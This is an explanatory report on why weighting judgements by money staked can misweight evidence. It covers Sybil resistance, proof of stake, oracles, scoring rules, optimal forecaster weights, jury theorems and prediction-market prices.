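# Why staking systems can misweight evidence: when money committed is a poor guide to good judgement

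## What staking is and why systems weight opinions by it

Staking means committing money, or digital tokens that stand in for money, to a system that can take it away. Bettors, traders in prediction markets, people who vote on disputed facts with tokens, and operators of the computers that keep cryptocurrencies running all do this. The sum a participant commits is the stake. Many of these systems also combine participants' judgements into a single result, such as a price, a probability or a ruling. In those systems, the stake usually sets the participant's weight, meaning their share of influence on the result. Weights sum to 1. If Ana stakes 60 tokens, Ben 30 and Chloe 10, and weight is proportional to stake, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

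Weighting opinions by the money staked on them makes most sense in systems that anyone can join without proving who they are, and blockchains are the clearest case. Juries and medical panels do not weight opinions this way.

### Why an open system cannot count heads

A blockchain is a shared record, usually of payments, that many computers copy and extend with no company or government in charge. The computers have to agree on which entries come next. Giving each participant one vote would be easy to abuse on an open network, because a participant there is only an account, and one person with a short script can open ten thousand accounts in an afternoon for almost nothing.

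In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many to gain influence. The name comes from *The Sybil Attack* (2002), in which Douceur asked how a member of a network could tell whether two others were distinct if members had contact only through messages. A trusted authority can certify identities, as governments do with passports. Without one, the network can only demand proof of some scarce resource, for instance by giving every supposed member a computational puzzle to solve at the same time.

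The test still lets one person hold several identities. Suppose the network wants to admit anyone with at least the resources of one ordinary laptop. An attacker with ρ times those resources can pass the test under ρ different names (rounded down), so the owner of fifty laptops gets fifty identities. If the tests come one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machine to pass under any number of names. Douceur concluded that no large network could realistically meet the conditions for keeping such an attacker out.

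Blockchain designers accepted that influence would follow some resource, so they chose the resource and counted it openly. Bitcoin counts computing work. Proof of stake, the main alternative, gives participants influence over the next block (a batch of new entries) in proportion to the tokens they have locked up. Locking serves the same purpose as Douceur's simultaneous test, since a token locked under one name cannot be locked under another at the same time. Splitting 1,000 tokens across a hundred accounts therefore gives no more influence than keeping them in one.

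### Proof of stake, step by step

Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, switched to proof of stake in 2022. *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, the guide on Ethereum's website, describes how staking works.

1. An owner of ether (ETH), the network's token, deposits at least 32 ETH and runs software that turns a computer into a validator.
2. Time runs in slots of 12 seconds. In each slot a random draw picks one validator to propose the next block, with chances in proportion to stake.
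3. A committee of other validators re-runs the transactions in the block and, if they check out, signs a vote for it, called an attestation. Every validator attests once in each epoch of 32 slots, or 6.4 minutes.
4. The network pays validators in ETH for this work and withholds the pay of those that fail to turn up.
5. Once votes representing two-thirds of all staked ETH back the same pair of checkpoints, the earlier one becomes final.

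Slashing, which takes away a participant's stake as a penalty, enforces the procedure. Validators are slashed for proposing more than one block in a single slot or for signing contradictory attestations. A lone offender loses about 1% of its stake, but the share rises when many validators offend at around the same time, since this suggests a coordinated attack, and can reach 100%. Attackers would lose at least a third of all staked ETH if they reversed a final block. Validators held a record 43.8 million ETH, or 35.9% of the supply, at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026), so a third comes to 14.6 million ETH.

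Slashing, the loss of stake for breaking a network's rules, applies whether or not the breach was deliberate. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) traces how 39 validators lost stake together on 10 September 2025. Their operator, Ankr, had mistakenly left the same signing keys active on two systems during maintenance, and the duplicate signatures broke the rule just as fraud would have. Slashing is rare. Data from the analysis firm Migalabs, reported in CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*, show 525 slashed validators since 2020, on a network that at one point had nearly 1.1 million.

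One operator can run many validators, so 1.1 million validators does not mean 1.1 million people. The Ethereum Foundation's *Treasury Staking Initiative* (2026) describes how the non-profit behind the network staked about 70,000 ETH. Because one validator can now hold up to 2,048 ETH, the foundation needed only about 35 signing keys. At 32 ETH each, it would have needed nearly 2,200 validators. Its influence is the same either way, about 0.16% of the September total, or one block in roughly 626. As other operators also merged their validators, the count fell to about 881,000 while the amount staked kept rising.

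Staked money is fairly concentrated. The asset manager Bitwise (2026) reported in July that most of the new stake in 2026 came from institutions such as exchange-traded funds and corporate treasuries. One company, Bitmine, held 6.09 million ETH on 22 November and had staked about 86% of it, according to EconoTimes' *Ether ETFs Record $592.7 Million Outflows* (2026). That stake is about 12% of the September total, enough to propose about one block in eight.

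### What a blockchain can check and what it cannot

A 12% share for one company matters less than it might seem, because validators do not decide what is valid. Any computer can re-run a transaction to check whether the payer had the funds and whether the signature matches. Eigen Labs, which builds staking services on top of Ethereum, points out in its white paper on the EIGEN token that even a majority of validators can only choose among valid blocks. If a majority signed an invalid block, the other validators and the users who run their own software would reject it and follow the minority's chain, and the tokens on the majority's chain would lose nearly all their value.

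Large stakeholders still have power. Those with a third of the stake can stop blocks from becoming final, and those with a majority can decide which of two valid histories prevails or keep someone's payments out. But there is usually no right answer about which valid block should come next. The network only has to settle on one, so weighting by money works as a convention for breaking ties.

Suppose a contract on the blockchain (a program that holds and pays out funds) depends on the price of bitcoin, and a staked participant reports that one bitcoin is worth one dollar. Anyone who follows markets can see the mistake, but the blockchain has, in Eigen Labs' words, "no locus to verify" it, because its programs work only on data already in the record. *Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns* (Pasdar, Dong and Lee, 2021) describes this as the oracle problem. An oracle is a procedure that tells a blockchain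 contract what happened in the outside world. One large class of oracles relies on voting, in which participants put stakes behind answers, matching answers earn rewards, and the rest draw penalties.

A rule of this kind compares answers only with one another, not with the facts. Eigen Labs objects that if most voters are dishonest, the penalty falls on the honest minority, which the company calls a "tyranny of the majority". An honest but mistaken majority would likewise penalise the voters who were right. Eigen Labs' remedy is to let anyone create a rival version of the token in which the offenders have lost their stake, and leave users to decide which version has value. The company reserves this for faults that all reasonable observers would recognise, which excludes matters of opinion such as which restaurant is the best in New York.

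Even that scheme suits forecasts badly, because someone who puts the chance of rain at 70% has committed no visible fault if the day stays dry.

### A bond and a weight

A stake can serve as a bond that makes lying expensive. If a liar would gain G and has a probability d of being caught and losing a stake of S, lying doesn't pay when d × S is greater than G. For example, a stake of 5,000 tokens with an even chance of detection gives an expected loss of 2,500, which is enough to outweigh a bribe of 1,000. Once the stake is large enough to deter lying, raising it further, say to 50,000, doesn't make the participant better informed.

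When stake is used as a weight, there is no such threshold, and every extra token moves the result. In the earlier example, suppose Ana puts the chance of some event at 20%, while Ben and Chloe both put it at 80%. The stake-weighted average is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, or 44%, compared with 60% if each opinion counts equally. If Ana triples her stake to 180 tokens, her weight rises to 0.82 and the combined probability drops to 31%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the event.

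On an anonymous network, requiring the same bond from every account and giving each account one vote does not separate voting weight from money. If the bond is 100 tokens, a holder of 1,000 tokens can open ten accounts and cast ten votes. Ethereum's 32 ETH deposits had the same result, with large holders running many validators. A system that requires bonds but cannot identify people therefore tends to weight votes by money, and there are proofs that resistance to Sybil attacks pushes towards weights in direct proportion to stake.

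The problems with staking systems come largely from using one number in these two ways. This is mostly harmless for keeping a ledger, but for judging a fact or a probability it helps only if people who commit more also tend to judge better. They might, since people may stake more when they know more, and those who keep losing eventually run out of money to stake. But people also stake more because they have more money.

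Four kinds of system depend on a link between money committed and good judgement. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. Traders move that price by spending money. A wagering mechanism is a one-shot contest in which each person submits a forecast and a sum of money, and a formula divides the pot according to how well the forecasts score. Token-weighted votes settle questions of fact, often the ones that determine a market's payout, and weight each voter by the tokens they hold or stake. In stake-scored AI networks, of which Bittensor is the best known, validators grade the work of people who supply AI models and other digital services. The network pays those suppliers in tokens according to the grades, and gives more weight to grades from validators with more stake behind them.

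### How to score a forecast

Testing whether good judges stake more money requires a measure of judgement that doesn't depend on money. This report uses reliability, which is how close a participant's judgements come to the truth over many questions. Measuring it takes some care when the judgements are probability forecasts, which are numbers from 0 to 1 for the chance that something will happen.

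A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. One natural rule that is not proper sets the penalty equal to the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so that a forecast of a 0.7 chance of rain gets a penalty of 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it stays dry. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for saying so, but only 0.30 for claiming that rain is certain, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

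The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, fixes this fault by squaring the distance between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a forecast made with certainty that turns out wrong. The same forecaster now expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 for an honest 0.7, against 0.22 for saying 0.6 and 0.30 for saying 1. In general, someone who believes p and reports q expects a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p.

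Log loss is also proper. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, so a forecast of a 0.7 chance of rain receives a penalty of 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it does not. Log loss differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes. A forecast of 0.99 for an event that does not happen receives a penalty of 0.98 under Brier, close to the maximum of 1, and 4.6 under log loss, which has no maximum.

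Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, and sees rain on about seventy of them, is well calibrated. Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Suppose it rains on half the days in a town. One forecaster says 50% every morning, while another says 90% on some days and 10% on others, and it rains at those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.09, where lower is better.

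Scores like these need many questions to separate skill from luck. If the true chance of rain is always 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.6 gets a better Brier score on every dry day than one who says 0.7 (0.36 against 0.49). Over the long run, the forecaster who says 0.7 leads by an average of 0.01 per question, but it takes about 340 independent questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error. New participants in an open system have no such record, but the system can count their stakes from the first day.

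## How much weight each forecaster should get, and what stake gives instead

A system with a long record on every participant could calculate how much weight each one should get. The calculation depends on whether people are estimating a number or voting yes or no. In both cases, the simplest version assumes that their errors are independent.

### Numerical estimates

Suppose several people estimate next year's inflation rate, and each estimate equals the true figure plus a random error that averages out at zero. The average size of a person's squared error is their error variance, written σ², so a more reliable person has a smaller σ². If person i has weight wᵢ, the error variance of the weighted average is

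w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … + wₙ²σₙ²

The weights appear squared because doubling a person's weight doubles what their error adds to the result, and variance counts the square of that.

Moving a little weight from Ana to Ben shrinks Ana's term at a rate proportional to her weight times her variance, and increases Ben's term at a rate proportional to his weight times his variance. If those two products differ, moving some weight towards the person with the smaller product reduces the total. At the best weights, therefore, w × σ² is the same for everyone, so each weight is proportional to 1/σ².

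If Ana's error variance is 1 and Ben's is 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined variance is 0.8. A plain average has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using Ana's forecast alone. So counting everyone equally can waste good information, and giving better judges more weight can improve the combined forecast.

When everyone has the same variance, the formula shrinks to σ² times the sum of the squared weights. A plain average of N people has a variance of σ²/N. A weighted crowd is therefore exactly as accurate as a plain average of

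1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

people. This is the effective number of forecasters. Ana, Ben and Chloe, with their weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, amount to 1/0.46, or about 2.2 people.

### One large stake among ten forecasters

Suppose one of ten equally good forecasters is a whale, a participant whose holdings are large enough to move a price or a vote alone. The whale holds 70% of the stake, and the other nine split the remaining 30% equally. The effective number of forecasters is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 1 / (0.49 + 0.01) = 2. If each forecaster is typically off by 10 points, a plain average is typically off by 3.2 points and the stake-weighted average by 7.1. Adding a million small forecasters to share the same 30% would raise the effective number only from 2.00 to 2.04.

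The whale may be a better forecaster than the others. Suppose the whale's error variance is r and each of the others has an error variance of 1. The combined forecast then has a variance of 0.49r + 0.01 with stake weights and 0.01r + 0.09 with equal weights. These are equal at r = 1/6, so stake weighting is better only if the whale's error variance is less than a sixth of each other forecaster's. Even at r = 1/6, a 70% weight is far too high. The whale should get six times the weight of each other forecaster, which is 6/15 or 40% of the total. This lowers the variance to 0.067, compared with 0.092 under either of the other methods. A 70% weight is right only when r = 1/21.

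The same sums for other shares, still with ten forecasters:

| Whale's share of stake | Effective number, if all are equally good | Whale's variance, relative to the others', below which stake weights beat equal weights | Relative variance at which the share is exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.0 | 63% | 44% |
| 40% | 5.0 | 33% | 17% |
| 70% | 2.0 | 17% | 5% |
| 90% | 1.2 | 11% | 1% |

Mild concentration costs little, and a modest edge in skill covers it. The demands on the whale become severe somewhere past 40%.

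### Yes-or-no votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote can become more accurate as more people vote. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) starts its analysis of token voting from this result, known as the jury theorem. The theorem assumes a question with one right answer and voters who each have the same chance p, above one half, of finding it independently. The majority's chance of being right then rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. If p is 60%, a majority of three voters is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and with p at 40% a majority of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time.

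Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, showed that the best rule for voters of unequal skill is a weighted majority in which each voter's weight is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. To see why, suppose yes and no start out equally likely. A yes from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of yes by 9, and a no from someone who is right 60% of the time divides them by 1.5. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote adds or subtracts that voter's weight.

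If votes are weighted by the log of the odds that the voter is right, a 90% voter gets ln 9, or 2.20, and a 60% voter gets ln 1.5, or 0.41. The 90% voter should therefore get 5.4 times the weight, enough to outweigh five 60% voters who all disagree with them, but not six. Someone who is right half the time gets no weight, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because their yes is evidence for no. Stakes cannot go below zero, so staking cannot give anyone a negative weight.

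If one of the 101 voters holds 51% of the votes, that voter decides every outcome. Everyone is still right 60% of the time, so the group is now right 60% of the time, instead of 98% with equal votes. Letting this voter decide would match a plain majority only if they were right 98.3% of the time. Even then, they should have only about as much weight as ten ordinary voters, or 9% of the total.

A whale can do most of this damage with far less than half the votes. If one person holds 10% of the votes and 100 others share the rest equally, the group is right about 93% of the time. This drops to 72% when the whale holds 20%, and to 60.3% at 30%, which is hardly better than the whale alone. The small voters split roughly 60 to 40 on a typical question, so their margin for the right answer is a fifth of the votes they hold, or 14% of all votes when they hold 70%. A whale with 30% who is wrong outvotes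 them almost every time. A whale does less harm when forecasts are averaged, and one with 30% of the weight among 100 small forecasters still leaves an effective number of about 10 forecasters.

Concentration on this scale is common. Strnad cites a survey by Feichtinger and colleagues of 21 decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which run largely on code and make decisions by token vote. In 17 of them, fewer than ten token holders or delegates (people who vote on others' behalf) controlled more than half of the votes. A well-meaning whale could repair the damage by casting only some of its tokens, and Strnad finds that this partial abstention works better for reaching correct decisions than explicitly transferring votes to delegates. The analysis assumes that voters know their own accuracy exactly and all want the right answer, which are strong assumptions for a whale that stands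 to gain or lose money from the outcome.

*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) shows that weights only loosely related to competence can correct almost any electorate that would otherwise tend to be wrong. Suppose half of a very large electorate is right 60% of the time and the other half 38%. The average is 49%, so a plain majority will be wrong. If the better half gets one and a half votes each on average, the weighted average is 51.2% and the majority will be right. But the result applies only to weights between 1 and some fixed maximum, and stakes have no such maximum. The limits ensure that everyone keeps a vote and that no one person can dominate a large crowd.

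In practice someone has to estimate p from a track record, a case Berend and Kontorovich (2013) study in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. Putting a short record straight into the log-odds formula gives infinite weight to a voter who has been right three times out of three, because their observed accuracy is 100%. For short records the paper analyses a simpler weight, the observed accuracy minus one half. A lucky beginner then gets a weight of at most 0.5, compared with 0.1 for someone with an observed accuracy of 60%, but this rule also fails to make full use of a single outstanding expert.

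Another argument for small groups is that becoming informed has a cost, which the jury theorem ignores. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) models a committee of paid delegates on a proof-of-stake network. Each delegate chooses an effort x between 0 and ½, is right with probability ½ + x, and attracts voting weight in proportion to x. This weighting is sensible because a voter's log-odds of being right are close to 4x when x is small. Effort costs money and the budget for rewards is fixed, so a larger committee of equal members spreads the same total effort more thinly.

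Suppose the budget pays for a total effort of ½, and good and bad proposals are equally common. One delegate who does all the work is always right. If 101 delegates share the work equally, each is right 50.5% of the time, and by Beccuti and Schneider's bound their collective decision is right at most 54% of the time. Concentrated influence can therefore produce better decisions than a large crowd if the people who did the work hold it, which this model assumes.

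### Shared errors

People read the same news and make the same assumptions, so their errors are rarely independent. Suppose the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). The error variance of the weighted average becomes

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × (w₁² + … + wₙ²)]

Averaging reduces forecasters' individual errors but not the error they share. When the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.3, ten equally weighted forecasters are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and adding more forecasters can't raise that figure above 3.3. Giving one of the ten 70% of the weight cuts it from 2.7 to 1.5. This loss is much smaller than the fall from 10 to 2 when errors are independent, because correlated forecasters have less diversity to lose.

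Shared errors can even favour the whale. Suppose again that all ten forecasters are equally good, but the nine small ones follow one another while the whale works alone. If the errors of the nine have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the whale's best weight is 36% rather than 10%. Once the correlation passes about 0.63, giving the whale 70% is more accurate than weighting all ten equally. If it reaches 1, the nine provide only as much information as one forecaster, so the best split is 50–50 between them and the whale. A Sybil attack, in which one person controls all nine accounts, produces this last case.

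Majority votes have a similar problem. Suppose 101 voters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is then right 98% of the time. If on three questions in ten they all rely on one source, which is also right 60% of the time, each voter is as accurate as before, but the majority's accuracy falls to 87%, and adding voters can never raise it above 88%.

### Influence in networks

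Unequal weights also arise without stakes, because people listen to some people more than others. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) asked when such a crowd reaches the truth. Everyone in their model starts with an independent, unbiased but noisy estimate. In each round, each person replaces their view with a weighted average of the views they listen to. Under mild conditions everyone converges on the same number, which is a weighted average of the starting estimates. The weights measure each person's influence and depend only on who listens to whom.

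In one of their examples, person 1 listens equally to persons 2 and 3, person 2 listens only to person 1, and person 3 listens only to person 2. Their long-run weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 respectively, although nobody chose these weights.

Golub and Jackson call a growing society wise if its shared view converges on the truth, and they prove that this happens if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero. If the largest weight is s, the effective number of forecasters lies between 1/s and 1/s², so it grows without limit as s shrinks towards zero. If s stays at 70%, the effective number never passes 2.04, however many people join.

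A small group can do the same harm as one person. If everyone keeps giving some minimum share of attention, even indirectly, to a group that does not grow with the society, the group's errors never average out. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) derives a similar condition for people who form their views one after another. Even where no one dominates, *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) finds that the final view may reflect only a fraction of the available information if many people start with no opinion.

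Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested the effect of centralisation on 1,360 people recruited online. Participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats, and earned more for more accurate answers. They answered once alone and then revised their answer twice. Each of the 13 trials had two networks of 40 people. In the decentralised network, everyone saw the average answer of four others. In the centralised network, a star, one randomly chosen person was connected to all 39 others, who saw only that person's answer. Another 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

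In the decentralised networks, the spread of answers fell by 43%, yet the group average became more accurate. Its error fell by 10%, from 0.69 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first-round answers, and 12 of the 13 groups improved. In the star networks, the spread fell almost as much, but accuracy did not reliably change. The error fell by 43% when the central person's first answer pulled the group average towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the average away. The group average did not improve when people revised their answers alone.

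Becker (2018), a dissertation of the same title, attributes the improvement in decentralised groups to a link between weight and reliability. People whose first answers were more accurate tended to revise them less, which gave them more influence. Groups in which this tendency was stronger improved more (its correlation with the change in error was −0.71). In the star networks it made no detectable difference, because the central person's position outweighed it. If everyone in a star group had been equally stubborn and had kept revising indefinitely, the central person would have ended up with half of the influence, and the 40 people would have been equivalent to about 3.9 equally weighted people.

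Picking a better central person would have been hard, because a person's errors on different kinds of question were barely correlated. The average correlation was 0.042 for counting questions and 0.029 for percentages. A stake keeps weight with the same person from one question to the next, which is useful only if that person's accuracy carries over too. These results may not apply to forecasting, where skill could well last longer than it does in guessing calories or counting sweets.

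Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, describes centralisation as the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq et al. (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, partly disagree. They reanalysed four experiments with 4,002 participants and concluded that the effect of social influence depends on both network structure and how people's first estimates are distributed. That fits the results from star networks, where the central person helped or hurt the group depending on how their estimate compared with the group's and the truth.

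### When stake weighting pays

An identity that Becker takes from the social scientist Scott Page shows exactly what stake weighting has to achieve:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance between each person's estimate and the crowd's. The identity also holds for weighted crowds if every average uses the same weights. Moving weight to a more reliable person reduces the crowd's error by lowering the average individual error, but concentrating weight on one person also lowers diversity, which increases the crowd's error.

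The ten-forecaster example shows the tradeoff between individual accuracy and diversity. Suppose again that the whale's error variance is a sixth of the others'. With equal weights, the average individual squared error is 0.917 and diversity is 0.825. With 70% of the weight on the whale, these fall to 0.417 and 0.325. Both fall by 0.5, so the crowd's error does not change. If the whale is no better than the others, the same shift in weight leaves the average individual error at 1 but lowers diversity from 0.9 to 0.5, so the crowd's error variance rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

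Stake weighting therefore helps when stake tracks reliability closely enough to make up for the lost diversity. A positive correlation between money and skill is not enough, because more diversity is lost as stakes become more concentrated. The same test applies to a market price that behaves like an average weighted by traders' money, and to a jury drawn by lottery with each person's chance of selection proportional to their stake.

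## How a prediction market turns money into weight

A prediction market publishes a price but not the weight each trader has in it, so anyone who wants to know a trader's influence has to derive it from how people bet.

The standard "yes" contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A matching "no" contract pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Together they always pay exactly $1, so their prices add up to $1. When yes trades at 39 cents, the buyer of yes pays 39 cents, the buyer of no pays 61 cents, and the exchange holds the dollar until the outcome is known, then pays it to the buyer who was right.

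At that price, traders who think the event more than 39% likely expect to profit by buying yes, and those who think it less likely expect to profit by buying no. The price therefore falls somewhere among the traders' beliefs, at a point that depends on how much money each of them will bet.

### When traders bet for long-run growth

Suppose a trader has $100 and thinks yes has a 70% chance when it costs 50 cents. Spending all the money on yes gives the largest expected profit, $40, but a trader who does this every time loses everything on the first wrong bet. Small fixed bets are safe, but the winnings don't compound. Kelly betting is a compromise in which the trader stakes the fraction of wealth that maximises its long-run growth rate, or equivalently the expected logarithm of wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012)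 derives the price in a market where everyone bets this way.

Call the price of yes π, a trader's belief p and their wealth W. Since a yes and a no together are as good as a dollar in cash, one can treat the trader as spending everything on contracts, a share x on yes and the rest on no. If the event happens, the trader ends up with xW/π, and if it doesn't, with (1 − x)W/(1 − π). The expected logarithm of wealth is

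p × ln(xW/π) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − x)W/(1 − π))

The choice of x affects only p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x), which is the negative of the expected log loss of someone who believes p and forecasts x. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the best x is p. A Kelly bettor therefore ends up with W × p/π after a yes and W × (1 − p)/(1 − π) after a no.

Trading moves money around without creating any. After a yes, the traders' combined wealth must equal what they started with. If trader i owns a share wᵢ of all the money in the market, then

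w₁p₁/π + w₂p₂/π + … = 1, and so π = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The price is the average of the traders' beliefs, and each trader's weight is their share of the wealth.

In practice, traders buy only the side they think is underpriced. If the price of yes is π and a trader believes its probability is p, they bet a fraction (p − π)/(1 − π) of their wealth on yes when p is above π, or (π − p)/π on no when p is below it. Suppose Ana brings $80 to the market and believes the probability is 0.3, while Ben and Chloe bring $10 each and believe it is 0.7 and 0.8. The price will be 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.39, although the plain mean of their beliefs is 0.60.

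| Trader | Wealth | Belief in yes | Bet at a price of 0.39 | Wealth after a yes | Wealth after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $80 | 0.3 | $18.46 on no | $61.54 | $91.80 |
| Ben | $10 | 0.7 | $5.08 on yes | $17.95 | $4.92 |
| Chloe | $10 | 0.8 | $6.72 on yes | $20.51 | $3.28 |

Ana's weight is 80%, although she puts up only 61% of the money at risk. Her wealth pulls the price close to her belief, so she has little reason to bet more. The effective number of forecasters in this market is 1.5.

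An 80% share is plausible. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) covers about 1.14 billion transactions on Polymarket, a large blockchain-based prediction market. In that data, the top 1% of wallets accounted for 79.2% of financial participation. That 1% is about 31,000 of 3.1 million wallets, so the figure doesn't mean that one person has Ana's position. Money traded is also only a rough stand-in for the wealth in the formula.

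### Confidence as a second multiplier

Many gamblers find full Kelly bets too risky and stake only a fraction λ of them, say a quarter. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is exactly what a full Kelly bettor would do after moving part of the way towards the market, to a belief of λp + (1 − λ)π. So λ works as a measure of confidence in one's own opinion against everyone else's. A trader with wealth W who bets a fraction λ also bets just like a full Kelly bettor with wealth λW, and the price becomes

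π = (λ₁w₁p₁ + λ₂w₂p₂ + …) / (λ₁w₁ + λ₂w₂ + …)

Weight is now proportional to wealth times confidence. If Ana bets at a quarter of the Kelly rate while Ben and Chloe bet at the full rate, the price rises from 0.39 to 0.53. If Ana bets at the full rate while Ben and Chloe bet at a quarter of it, the price falls to 0.33. If all three bet at the same fraction of the Kelly rate, the price stays at 0.39.

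Traders can correct the weights themselves, since a rich trader who knows little can bet little. But they have to judge for themselves how confident to be, and most people have reason to be modest. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online contest called ProbabilitySports in which the unweighted average forecast beat 99.7% of the participants. An overconfident trader's mistake affects the price before the trader loses money on it.

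### When traders bet everything

Kelly betting is an assumption, and the price formula depends on it. Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considered traders who care only about expected profit and have fixed budgets. Such a trader puts the whole budget on yes if their belief is above the price and on no if it is below, however small the gap. The price of yes then equals the fraction of the money that is on yes, which means that

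π = the share of money held by people whose belief is above π

The price now separates people who think the event likelier than the price from those who think it less likely, and how far their beliefs are from the price makes no difference. At a price of 0.33, a third of the money belongs to people who put the probability above 0.33. The price would be the same whether they all put it at 0.34 or were all certain the event would happen.

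Manski turned this into limits on the mean belief. The mean is highest when everyone whose belief is above the price is certain of the event (belief 1) and everyone else is just below the price, which gives π × 1 + (1 − π) × π = 2π − π². It is lowest when the first group is only just above the price and the rest think the event impossible, which gives π². A price of 0.50 is therefore compatible with any mean belief between 0.25 and 0.75. At 0.95 the range narrows to between about 0.90 and 1.00. These limits assume that people's budgets are unrelated to their beliefs. If they are related, the limits apply to the mean belief per dollar, and the mean belief per person could fall outside them.

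If everyone in the three-trader market bet everything, the price would settle at exactly 0.30, Ana's belief. That price requires $30 of the $100 to be on yes, and Ben and Chloe have only $20 between them. Ana supplies the other $10, because at 0.30 she expects the same return from either side.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that Manski's traders were a "worst-case scenario". Real people avoid risk, and a risk-averse trader bets more as the gap between belief and price widens, so the size of the disagreement again affects the price. They calculated prices for several degrees of risk aversion and found that when beliefs were spread over a range of ten percentage points, the price was typically within a point of the mean belief. The difference between price and mean belief grew when beliefs were more scattered and when the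 price was close to 0 or 1. *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, a separate reply by Steven Gjerstad, also attributes this difference to risk aversion and the distribution of beliefs.

On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while polls found that 62% of people thought he was the likelier winner. Wolfers and Zitzewitz estimated the mean belief about his chance of winning that would fit both numbers, and got between 0.54 and 0.59 under every combination of assumptions they tried. They also compared 1.4 million probability forecasts from a free American football contest with real-money prices for the same games. The prices were generally close to the mean forecast, though somewhat more extreme.

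Wolfers and Zitzewitz answer Manski well on the shape of the formula but less well on money, because they assumed in both tests that wealth was unrelated to beliefs. When wealth and beliefs are related, their result is the same as that of Beygelzimer and colleagues, a wealth-weighted mean, and Ana's market shows how far that can be from the unweighted mean. In their study of election betting, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) still use the dollar-weighted mean as their benchmark, but note that the true relation depends on how beliefs and stakes are distributed.

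*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, replied more bluntly by asking who had ever claimed that the price was the mean belief. It argued that proponents claim the price predicts well, and that Manski had not offered a way of combining opinions that predicts better. That is fair, but a price that generally predicts well can still give far too much weight to one trader on a particular question.

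Even if traders had equal wealth, the price would not be an ideal summary of their evidence. *Condorcet Markets* (Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi, 2023) replaces the voters in Condorcet's jury theorem with traders who have equal money and one independent signal each. If the traders are Kelly bettors, the price favours the same answer as a vote in which someone who is right with probability q has weight q − ½. A 90% trader then counts four times as much as a 60% trader, but would count 5.4 times as much under the best rule. If the traders bet everything, the price favours the answer that more of them back. The Kelly bettors' price is an average of their beliefs, so it also understates agreement. If two independent signals are each right 70% of the time and both point to yes, they justify a probability of 84%, but the price would be 0.70.

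### Settled bets as a correction

The case for weighting by wealth is stronger over many questions than over one. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that if people with a record of accurate judgement grow richer, the wealth-weighted average may predict better than the unweighted one. Siemroth's *Why prediction markets work* (2014) adds that richer people might be better informed from the start, because people with more money to invest gain more from research. At a price of 0.50, a Kelly bettor who learns that the true chance is 0.70 expects to gain 16% of their wealth. That is $16 for someone with $100 and $16,000 for someone with $100,000, so only the richer one would pay $1,000 to find out. This incentive doesn't guarantee that richer people do the research.

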